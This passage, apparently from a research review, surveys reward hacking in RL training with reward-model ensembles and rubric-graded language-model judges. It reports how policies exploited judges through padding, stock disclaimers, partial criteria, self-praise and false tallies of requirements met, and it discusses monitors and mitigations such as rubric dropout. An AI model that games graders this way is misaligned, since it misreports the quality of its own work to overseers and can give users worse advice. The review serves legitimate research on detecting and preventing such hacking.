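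In all three cases, the policy found a simple pattern that every reward model scored highly. The researchers suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well for borderline answers but poorly for answers far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. These runs contradict the premise that shared exploits are harder to find than good answers, at least for simple patterns in length and format.

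The amount of hacking measured also depended on the reference evaluation. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data detected less hacking than a separate language model judge that had never seen the data. A reference trained on the same labels as the ensemble can miss errors that the two share.

### Tests since 2025

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared one reward model with an uncertainty-weighted ensemble of three smaller models that together had about as many parameters. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a gold model preferred the policy's answer to a human reference answer.

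| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

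The ensemble did worse than a single reward model on all the summarisation tests. On general instructions, a single reward model made the policies worse than before, while the ensemble avoided this but barely improved them. Four of the six ensemble results come from a single training run. With Pythia 1B, the ensemble did no better when its members were larger, which counts against the obvious explanation that they were too small.

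Ono and colleagues got better results with a single reward model by using it more cautiously. Their method weakens or even reverses the update from an answer if a small change to the reward model would flip the sign of that answer's advantage. With Pythia 1B, the method reached 60.0% on summaries.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, tried to get the benefit of an ensemble from one reward model. They copied some of the model's layers into eight "experts", trained them together on preference data, and then averaged the experts' parameters back into one model. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the versions trained with four or six experts active at a time generally earned higher gold scores than four-member ensembles under all three aggregation rules. The gold score still fell after its peak. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models,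 so it may have missed some shared errors here too.

Given these results, it is hard to treat an ensemble as a safe default, because its benefit depends on the task and on how else the same computation could be used.

### How often language model judges err together

One might expect judges built on different language models to make much less similar errors than judges that differ only in random seed. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people.

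In a panel of nine judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A simulated panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors was right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. On pairs of answers from RewardBench, the panel scored 92.7%, lower than the best judge's 95.5%.

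Rewording the instructions for all nine judges hardly changed the effective number. Asking them to reason in writing first lowered it to 1.9, because their reasoning tended to lead them to the same mistakes. These tasks have one right label per item, and correlations may differ when judges grade an essay or a web page.

Choosing judges from different developers can make their errors less similar, but not reliably. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But in Kohli's panel, the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found that a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes.

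The policy also resembles the graders. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of weaker models because they mark a wrong answer as right when they would have made the same mistake. The policy therefore doesn't have to search for errors that the graders will miss, because it already makes some of the same errors they do.

The premise that different graders err differently is therefore only partly true. The measured correlations are well below 1, and the panel in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members. But panels of nine or 21 judges were equivalent to only two or three independent judges.

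### From random seeds to rubrics

The formula for the variance of the mean also applies to rubrics, but r for rubrics cannot be inferred from the experiments with random seeds, because the two kinds of grader differ in different ways. Reward models with different seeds learn the same task from the same data and differ by chance. Alternative rubrics have different criteria, but the same judge usually applies them all.

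A single judge's verdicts on separate questions tend to be correlated. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this halo effect in essay marking. A judge's scores for different traits were still correlated at 0.26 on average (0.15 to 0.49 across 12 judges) after allowing for the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity. If errors under different rubrics were correlated at 0.26, even an unlimited number of rubrics would be equivalent to fewer than four independent graders.

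The closest comparison to using several rubrics comes from studies that varied the prompt, and their results are discouraging. *SynthAVE* concludes that a new prompt adds little compared with a new model family. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had judges predict which version of a web page or product would do better in a real trial. Two judges that differed only in their prompt, or only in their model, agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as either agreed with the real results. Mixing prompts or models within a panel made no clear difference to accuracy. However, a rubric can change a judge's task more than these prompts did, because it can add a criterion the judge would otherwise have ignored.

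Changing the judge also has limits. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two quite different kinds of judge made errors on the same items. This may be because the rubric left conventions unstated, in which case another judge using the same rubric would make errors too.

A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose that the error variance of one judge with one rubric is 1. Of this, 0.2 comes from errors common to all judges and rubrics, 0.3 from the judge's own biases, 0.3 from the rubric's own gaps, and 0.2 from slips specific to that pairing. With p judges and q rubrics in every combination,

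variance of the mean error = 0.2 + 0.3/p + 0.3/q + 0.2/(pq)

| Graders | Scores per answer | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 judge, 1 rubric | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 judge, 4 rubrics | 4 | 0.625 |
| 4 judges, 1 rubric | 4 | 0.625 |
| 2 judges, 2 rubrics | 4 | 0.55 |
| 4 judges, 4 rubrics | 16 | 0.36 |

The shares are invented, but the pattern holds whenever judges and rubrics both add their own errors. In that case, varying both is better than varying only one for the same number of scores.

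Rubrics have one advantage over random seeds because a designer can choose them to err in opposite directions. If padding raises an answer's score by 0.2 under a rubric for completeness and lowers it by 0.2 under a rubric for concision, the mean doesn't change. Such errors are negatively correlated, so averaging reduces them more than it would if they were independent. With r = −0.2, averaging four graders leaves only 10% of a single grader's error variance. But the designer has to foresee the exploit. Moonshot's rubrics for Kimi K2, for example, favoured confident answers, and none of them offset this.

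The formula also assumes that all graders are meant to measure the same quality. Rubrics that represent different tastes measure different qualities, so a low correlation between their scores may reflect different priorities and provide no protection against errors. Those different priorities are still useful when the aim is to avoid overfitting to one preference signal. The theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues is more welcome in this case, because a policy that converges on the average of many legitimate tastes no longer serves just one. The average still depends on which rubrics the designer includes, so if three of four reward long answers, the policy will learn to write long answers.

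## How policies exploit a rubric and its judge

A policy can exploit a judge's errors in applying a rubric, or gaps in the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured the two problems separately.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a reference panel

Their main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. They trained it on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection of machine-written rubrics. In each domain, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The four runs shared all other settings.

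As a reference evaluation, a panel of three frontier models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel's scores were not used in the training reward. Because the answers and rubrics were the same, any gap between the training reward and the panel's reward comes from the judge, not the rubric.

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts with the panel's majority vote.

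| Judge | Domain | Same verdict as the panel | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

They also checked the models against medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each domain as met or unmet. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights met and unmet criteria equally. The strong judge scored about 80, within the panel's range, and the weak judge scored 74.5 to 76.3. Each panel member also matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts, so the members probably disagree with the experts on some of the same criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore treat the panel as a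 stronger reference, not as the truth.

### The exploitation rate

A rising training reward can mix real improvement with wrong credits. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what the policy had just learned. Every 25 training steps, they had the policy answer 300 test prompts and listed the criteria that the judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

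exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all new credits)

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.3, and all three panel models reject one of the criteria weighted 1.0. The rate is then 1.0/2.3, or 43%. If only two panel models reject it, the rate is zero, so the measure tends to understate the problem.

| Domain | Weak judge, start of training | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
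|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

With the strong judge, the rate showed no upward trend, and the training reward and the panel's reward rose together. With the weak judge in medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 while the training reward kept rising.

The share of new credits that were wrong could have risen from 39% to 65% because real progress slowed, even if the policy didn't exploit the judge any faster. For example, if one stretch of training produces 100 correct new credits and 60 wrong ones, and a later stretch produces 30 correct and 60 wrong, the share rises from 38% to 67%. Either way, most of the new credits the weak judge gave late in training were wrong.

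The medical runs showed a similar pattern on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs. They also tried the medical run under the weak judge with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies received higher rewards from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

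### Three kinds of judge error

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judge's explanation and the panel's objections and wrote a sentence on why the judge had made the mistake. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into categories.

The table uses invented answers to illustrate the differences for one of the medical criteria. The criterion requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

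| Error | What the judge does | An answer it might wrongly credit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | Accepts one part of a requirement as the whole | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass", with no mention of dilution | 36.0% |
| Treating the implicit as explicit | Fills in a claim that the answer never makes | "Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy and usually harmless" | 34.6% |
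| Imprecise matching | Accepts the right topic or a related idea | "Pregnancy causes many changes in the blood" | 29.4% |

The most common error of all, at 32.9%, was to accept one of two required elements.

GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two judges made each type of error in nearly the same proportions, in both domains and at every stage of training. This is evidence against the premise that different graders err differently. If two judges both tend to overlook the second half of a requirement, adding the second judge does little to catch the first one's errors.

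However, a similar mix of errors doesn't establish that the judges err on the same answers. Both could overlook half-met requirements but in different answers, and averaging their verdicts would then remove some of the errors. The design may also make the judges look more alike than they are. Both are OpenAI models, and GPT-5.4 was instructed to leave the subject matter out of its descriptions, which hides any difference in the judges' subject knowledge.

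### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that requires no outside judge, the self-internalization gap. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it produces when given the rubric.

They first put the rubric into the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each test prompt. They then computed how probable the policy finds each token of those answers with the rubric in view and without it:

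gap = average of [log(probability without the rubric) − log(probability with the rubric)]

If a token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the token contributes log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. The expected gap is never above zero. As it approaches zero, the policy's output without the rubric becomes more like its output with the rubric.

Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero midway through training and then stalled or widened, while under the strong judge it kept closing. In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The training reward could not be used to find that peak because it was highest at or near the end of every run.

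The signal would be misleading if the answers written with the rubric got worse during training, because the gap could then close without any improvement. In the two weak-judge runs, where this was most likely, those answers stayed good, with panel scores of 0.75 to 0.83 in medicine and 0.65 to 0.69 in science. Even the untrained medical policy scored 0.75 when it could read the rubric, about twice the trained policy's best score without it. Longer answers don't explain the pattern either, because answers lengthened most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

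The gap can show that training has stopped bringing the policy closer to the rubric, but it doesn't measure the rubric's quality. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap improved until the end, but the policy had a different problem.

### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare this policy's answers to the untrained model's, both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The three models also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7.

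| Quality, rated without the rubric | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The panel also applied the rubric, so judge error can't explain the reversal. A better judge still helped: the drop in overall rating shrank from 2.26 points with the weak judge to about 1 with the strong one in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

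Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same model on the same medical data with a newer judge, and the result was even more one-sided. The trained policy's answers were almost four times as long as the untrained model's and won only 3.1% of comparisons judged without a rubric. In science, the trained policy won 38.6%, close to the 37.6% in Mahmoud and colleagues' science run with the strong judge.

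These win rates depend heavily on the instructions for the comparison. Mahmoud and colleagues told the panel to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice but favours the untrained model's style. Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions for their main results, then tried different ones on some of their policies. With the new instructions, one policy's win rate against the untrained model rose from 14.3% to 65.2%. They did not repeat this check for the policy trained on the ordinary rubric reward, so the size of its decline is uncertain.

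*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also compared trained and untrained models without a rubric, using two judges and four domains. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained model.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges rated medical answers worse after training and written work better, but in science one judge rated the answers better and the other rated them worse. The decline in medicine is therefore well supported, but training on rubrics doesn't make answers worse in every field.

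### What the rubrics reward

To find out why the medical answers got worse, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts as presence or absence criteria. Presence criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style. Absence criteria require it to avoid something, such as a false statement or invented eligibility rules. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

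During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, such as a stock sentence advising the reader to see a doctor, which is easy to add to any answer.

Under these weights, this trade increases the total reward. The gain on presence criteria added 0.902 × 14.9, or about 13.4 points. If the policy had failed every absence criterion it originally met, it would have lost only 0.086 × 51.6, or about 4.4 points.

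Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters over the training run. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false was unrelated to the number of presence criteria met. The policy made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, which suggests that the rubric encouraged overlong answers more than careless ones.

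Mahmoud and colleagues say that these correlations don't establish the cause. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes their emphasis on missing criteria, because changing only how the verdicts were added up recovered part of the lost quality. It also found that length is not the main cause, since policies trained to write answers 42% shorter did no better on the physicians' criteria.

In an experiment in the same paper, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again to see which changes the reward favoured. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, and recommending a needless, risky test raised it by 0.3. Harmless rewording changed the reward by about a point, so neither the deletion nor the risky test made a detectable difference.

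A policy can therefore score higher by dropping the main advice and mentioning one more condition. For the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in verbose text. In a repeat of the medical runs, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

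The two explanations fit together because, in a weighted sum, easy points from presence criteria make up for a missed decision. The missing penalties also matter, because no way of adding up the verdicts can punish a needless test that no criterion mentions.

*QUBRIC* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside medicine. With rubrics in which 67% of the criteria required specific facts, compliance with "must not" criteria fell by 30 percentage points during training. Answers grew 56% longer, and hedging more than doubled.

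### Why more rubrics of the same kind may not help

Ryu and colleagues tried to supply the missing criteria by adding two general ones to every medical rubric. One required every part of the answer to be necessary, and the other required every claim to be correct. The win rate against the untrained model rose from 3.1% to 4.3%, and the answers were still about three and a half times as long as the untrained model's. Giving the existing absence criteria more weight brought the win rate to 8.5%.

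One likely reason is that two general criteria carry little weight beside a long list of specific ones. Another is that they are hard for judges to apply. Ryu and colleagues compared their training judge with three frontier models. Its verdicts correlated with the frontier models' verdicts at 0.72 on whether an answer met a rubric's criteria, but at only 0.53 on whether a sentence was necessary.

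None of these experiments trained a policy on several complete rubrics for the same prompt, so we can only infer what they imply for rubric ensembles. Suppose four language models each write a rubric for a medical question, and each gives 90% of the weight to content that should appear. The average of the four rubrics also gives it 90%. Packing more relevant facts into an answer raises all four scores, so using their mean or minimum as the reward doesn't discourage it. The rubrics' errors here are almost perfectly correlated, even if no two rubrics share a criterion.

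The rubrics have this bias because an author can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not all the ways an answer might mislead or ramble. Several authors working from the same instructions will probably leave out the same things.

Not every omission is serious. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which incomplete rubrics reduced scores only gradually, whereas reversing the criteria cut them from 23.4 to 2.9. The RubricHub rubrics are probably more harmful than an ordinary incomplete rubric because their omissions are so one-sided.

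### Policies that vouch for their own answers

A policy can also exploit a judge by including praise for the answer in the answer itself. He, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *AdvancedIF* that they saw this early in their work at Meta, while training Llama 4 Maverick to follow instructions. The reward was 1 if the judge found every criterion met and 0 otherwise, and the policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers.

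In one example, a user wants a party invitation with only five exclamation marks. The policy uses too many, then adds a tally that counts "!!!" as one mark to get five. It then rewrites the invitation repeatedly. In another example, a teacher asks for number jokes for a kindergarten class, and the policy follows each joke with a note on which requirements it satisfies.

The judge in the invitation example was an ordinary Llama 4 Maverick model, whose verdicts matched those of human annotators poorly (an F1 score of 0.515, where 1 is perfect). After He and colleagues fine-tuned it on human verdicts, the score rose to 0.728. They also added two criteria to every rubric. One requires that the answer contain no odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires that it not break off mid-sentence. An answer that fails any criterion, including these two, gets a reward of zero.

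He et al. report that the added criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. They give individual examples but no count of how often such remarks appeared before and after. Still, Moonshot and Ant Group also found the trick worth writing rules against.

### Planting a bias to see whether training finds it

In an ordinary training run, a judge has many biases at once, and no one knows the true quality of the answers. Wang and colleagues got around both difficulties by planting a bias of their own. In their training environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric, and a second looks only for a chosen feature and pays a bonus if it finds it:

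training reward = rubric score + α × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

In the main experiments, α was 0.5. The researchers tracked quality with the rubric score alone, which they call the clean reward. To check it, two of them graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean reward by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on the instruction-following dataset VerInstruct and on HealthBench. They planted four biases in the second judge, one at a time, so that it gave a bonus for particular words or phrases, warm closing wishes, self-praise, or a fixed answer format. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. In those six, the bonus became a substantial part of the reward, the rewarded feature became more common among the highest-scoring answers,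 and the clean reward levelled off or fell.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular phrases | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

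The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers, so training on quality would have spread it anyway. Within each dataset, the policy found biases with higher odds ratios sooner. There were only six runs, but the pattern held for the two settings that the researchers repeated with other values of α.

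The feature was rare to begin with in the two settings without hacking (closing wishes on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench). Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy would have needed much longer to come across it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) support this idea in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using small models and judges that check maths answers. For each trick, they multiplied how often the untrained policy produced it by how often it fooled the judge. In all 12 of their main runs with hacking, the policy first adopted the trick with the highest product. A list of a judge's weaknesses is therefore a poor guide to which hacks will emerge unless it also accounts for how often the untrained policy produces each trick.

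This may be why self-praise appeared late in CHERRL but early at Meta. The models, judges and prompts all differed, so the order in the table is not a ranking of dangers.

The hacked policies became worse at following instructions. On IFBench, which tests this skill, they scored between 23.7 and 27.3, compared with 31.7 for the untrained model and 33.3 for the policy trained without a planted bias. On HealthBench, two of the three hacked policies still beat the untrained model's 42.8, but the one that had learned self-praise scored 36.1.

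A benchmark judged by a language model could miss this. On Arena-Hard, the policy that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a planted bias. Gupta and Joshi report that the adversarial outputs that also fooled a gold-standard judge won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons on a newer version of Arena-Hard. The same objection applies to Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, since they can't rule out shared weaknesses with the training judges.

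Reading the training logs may be a better safeguard. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares answers from different stages of training without access to the clean reward. It detected the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking started were within 20 steps of the researchers' own on average. Simpler monitors that read a fixed sample of answers missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Because every run contained hacking, the test could not be used to measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

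CHERRL also gives a rough idea of what averaging rubrics might achieve. If one of two rubrics gives a bonus of 0.5 for a feature and the other gives none, the average bonus is 0.25. Wang and colleagues didn't test a second rubric, but they did vary the bonus for particular phrases on HealthBench. Hacking began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, step 91 with 0.5 and step 133 with 0.3. Smaller bonuses delayed hacking but didn't prevent it, so adding a rubric that gives no bonus for the feature would probably do the same.

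## Experiments that vary or balance the rubric during training

The closest published tests of the multi-rubric defence mostly start from one rubric per prompt and vary which criteria count or how much weight each gets. A few add a second kind of grader or pool criteria written from several points of view. Some of these experiments measure reward hacking by comparing the training reward with a reference evaluation. Others report only higher benchmark scores, which a more informative reward can produce even if the policy exploits it just as much.

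### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, a team led by researchers at Scale AI trained policies on randomly thinned rubrics. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt.
2. The judge checks every answer against the whole rubric, in one request per answer.
3. A program removes a random share f of the criteria, always leaving at least three.
4. Each answer's reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that it meets.
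5. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages, dividing by the group's standard deviation σ.

The program drops the same criteria for all 16 answers, so their rewards stay comparable. It makes a new random draw the next time the prompt comes up. Dropout requires no extra judging, because the judge has already checked every criterion.

The team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the medical and science parts of RubricHub, the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to prompts from two benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard (a difficult part of HealthBench) and ResearchQA (scholarly questions). Both benchmarks have their own rubrics, so the test also covers a change in criteria. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, so the team didn't train on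 its scores.

The team used this design to measure reward hacking and found that it occurred. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the largest medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's scores, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, 30% dropped | Medicine, 50% dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, 30% dropped | Science, 50% dropped |
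|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The clearest result is for the largest model on science. At step 600, the training judge credited nearly the same share of criteria with and without dropout (88.3% and 89.5%). The stronger judge credited 53.4% after training with half the criteria dropped and 46.0% after training on the full rubric, so more of the dropout policy's score reflected criteria it actually met.

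Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. By step 600, the science policy trained on the full rubric had fallen 21.5 points from its peak, and the policy trained with half the criteria dropped had fallen 16.4. Their peaks were close, at 67.5 and 69.8, so a developer who stopped each run at its best point would have gained little from dropout. But finding that point requires a trustworthy reference evaluation, which means using the expensive judge that dropout is meant to help developers avoid during training.

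The team trained each policy in the table once, except the 4B medical policy with half the criteria dropped, which it trained twice. One of those runs scored 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1, slightly below the 23.2 of the run without dropout. Medical gains of one to three points could therefore be due to chance. So could the differences between dropout rates on the 8B medical policy, which scored 28.7, 29.2, 28.5, 30.1 and 27.7 as the rate rose from 20% to 60%. The gains of six and seven points in science are less likely to be due to chance.

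### Why templates might stop paying

In the team's explanation, generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts, and a policy can satisfy that one by opening every answer with a bulleted summary. Late in the science run without dropout, every answer ran to the length limit, and most consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. With dropout, such a trick raises the reward only when its criterion is among those kept. The team argues that training therefore never reliably reinforces the trick, and that the policy has to answer the question.

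But dropout makes every other way of earning points equally unreliable. As with choosing whole rubrics at random, the average reward favours much the same answers as before. The team's own appendix shows this for the advantage before the division by σ. Let wₖ be the weight of criterion k, and δₖ the answer's verdict on it minus the group's average verdict. Then

average advantage with dropout = (1 − f) × advantage under the full rubric

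variance added by dropout = f(1 − f) × (w₁²δ₁² + … + wₖ²δₖ²)

Dropout multiplies all average advantages by the same factor, 1 − f, so it affects answers differently only through the noise it adds. Suppose one answer beats its group on a single criterion worth 0.4, and another beats it on four criteria worth 0.1 each. With f at 50%, both have an average advantage of 0.2, but the first answer's advantage is either 0.4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 0.1. The team suggests that this noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion, but calls this an intuition, not an established mechanism.

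The intuition applies better to a trick that works on one prompt than to a template that works on many. The program randomly chooses which criteria to keep for each prompt separately, so if a batch has 64 prompts whose rubrics all include "well-organized", the criterion is kept for about 32 of them at every step. Responses that use the template are therefore still rewarded in every update, and the noise largely averages out.

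The criteria also vary less over time than the method's description suggests. The 600 steps covered the training prompts about 1.3 times, so most prompts had only one or two random selections of criteria. The team didn't try a run in which each prompt kept the same random half throughout. Such a run would show whether changing the criteria matters or whether using fewer of them is enough.

The division by σ offers another explanation. For example, a group might contain two answers, where the first meets one criterion worth 3 points and the second meets two others worth 1 point each. Under the full rubric, the first answer always wins and gets an advantage of +1. If each criterion is dropped half the time, ignoring the rule that three must remain, the first answer wins whenever the 3-point criterion is kept, which is 50% of the time. The second wins 37.5% of the time, and neither scores in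 the remaining cases. The first answer's average advantage falls from +1 to +0.125.

Combined with the division, dropout can shift influence from heavily weighted criteria to lightly weighted ones. This helps if the policy is exploiting a heavily weighted criterion, but hurts if the lightly weighted ones measure little of value.

The gains fit the template explanation. On the largest science policy, dropping half the criteria raised the share of comparison criteria met from 41.9% to 55.9%, and of criteria about limitations from 52.4% to 64.8%. Criteria asking for examples gained only 3.9 points. The dropout policies' outputs also stayed more varied. But any method that delayed the shift towards templates would probably have similar effects.

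### Near-copies of a criterion

Random dropout is less effective when several criteria in a rubric reward the same feature. If the program drops each of three such criteria with a probability of 50%, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. The team's Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording in advance and drops each group as a unit, which raises that probability to 50%.

The 16 criteria in one medical rubric are so repetitive that they fall into only five groups. The prompt asks at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion requires two synonyms for the condition to appear at least twice each, and another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A policy can meet both without giving the correct age range.

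Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of domain and model size. The largest gain is doubtful because it comes from the second runs of the 4B medical policy, and in the first runs ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points. A developer with several rubrics gains little by leaving one out if the others reward the same trick.

### Giving more weight to informative criteria

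Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* that a criterion's importance to people differs from its usefulness for training at a given moment. If every answer in a group meets a criterion, or none does, that criterion doesn't distinguish between them. The paper's method, POW3R, keeps the human weights for evaluation but shifts the training reward towards criteria the current policy can learn from.

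*Rubric Dropout* tested a version of POW3R that multiplied each criterion's weight by a factor between 0.67 and 1.5, depending on how much the verdicts varied within the group. The 8B medical policy averaged 27.0 with the stronger judge, compared with 28.2 for the plain rubric. The share of criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected was also higher, at 42.2% compared with 40.4%. The paper suggests that the criteria with varied verdicts may often be the ones the policy is just starting to game.

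That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The 1.2-point gap is smaller than the gap between the two identical dropout runs, and the team left out POW3R's smoothing over time and its balancing of criterion categories. Yazdani and colleagues found that POW3R beat plain GRPO by 0.9 points on average rubric scores. Their comparison measures a benchmark gain, so both results could be right.

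### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO*, by researchers at NVIDIA, deals with information that GRPO loses when it adds several rewards together first. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two answers, and the worse answer earns neither reward. The better answer may earn one reward or both, but after dividing by σ its advantage is the same in either case. GDPO normalises first and adds afterwards:

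advantage of answer i = w₁(rᵢ₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + … + wₙ(rᵢₙ − μₙ)/σₙ

Here rᵢₖ is the answer's score on reward k, and μₖ and σₖ are that reward's mean and standard deviation in the group. An answer that earns both rewards now gets twice the advantage of one that earns a single reward. A final rescaling across the batch keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards.

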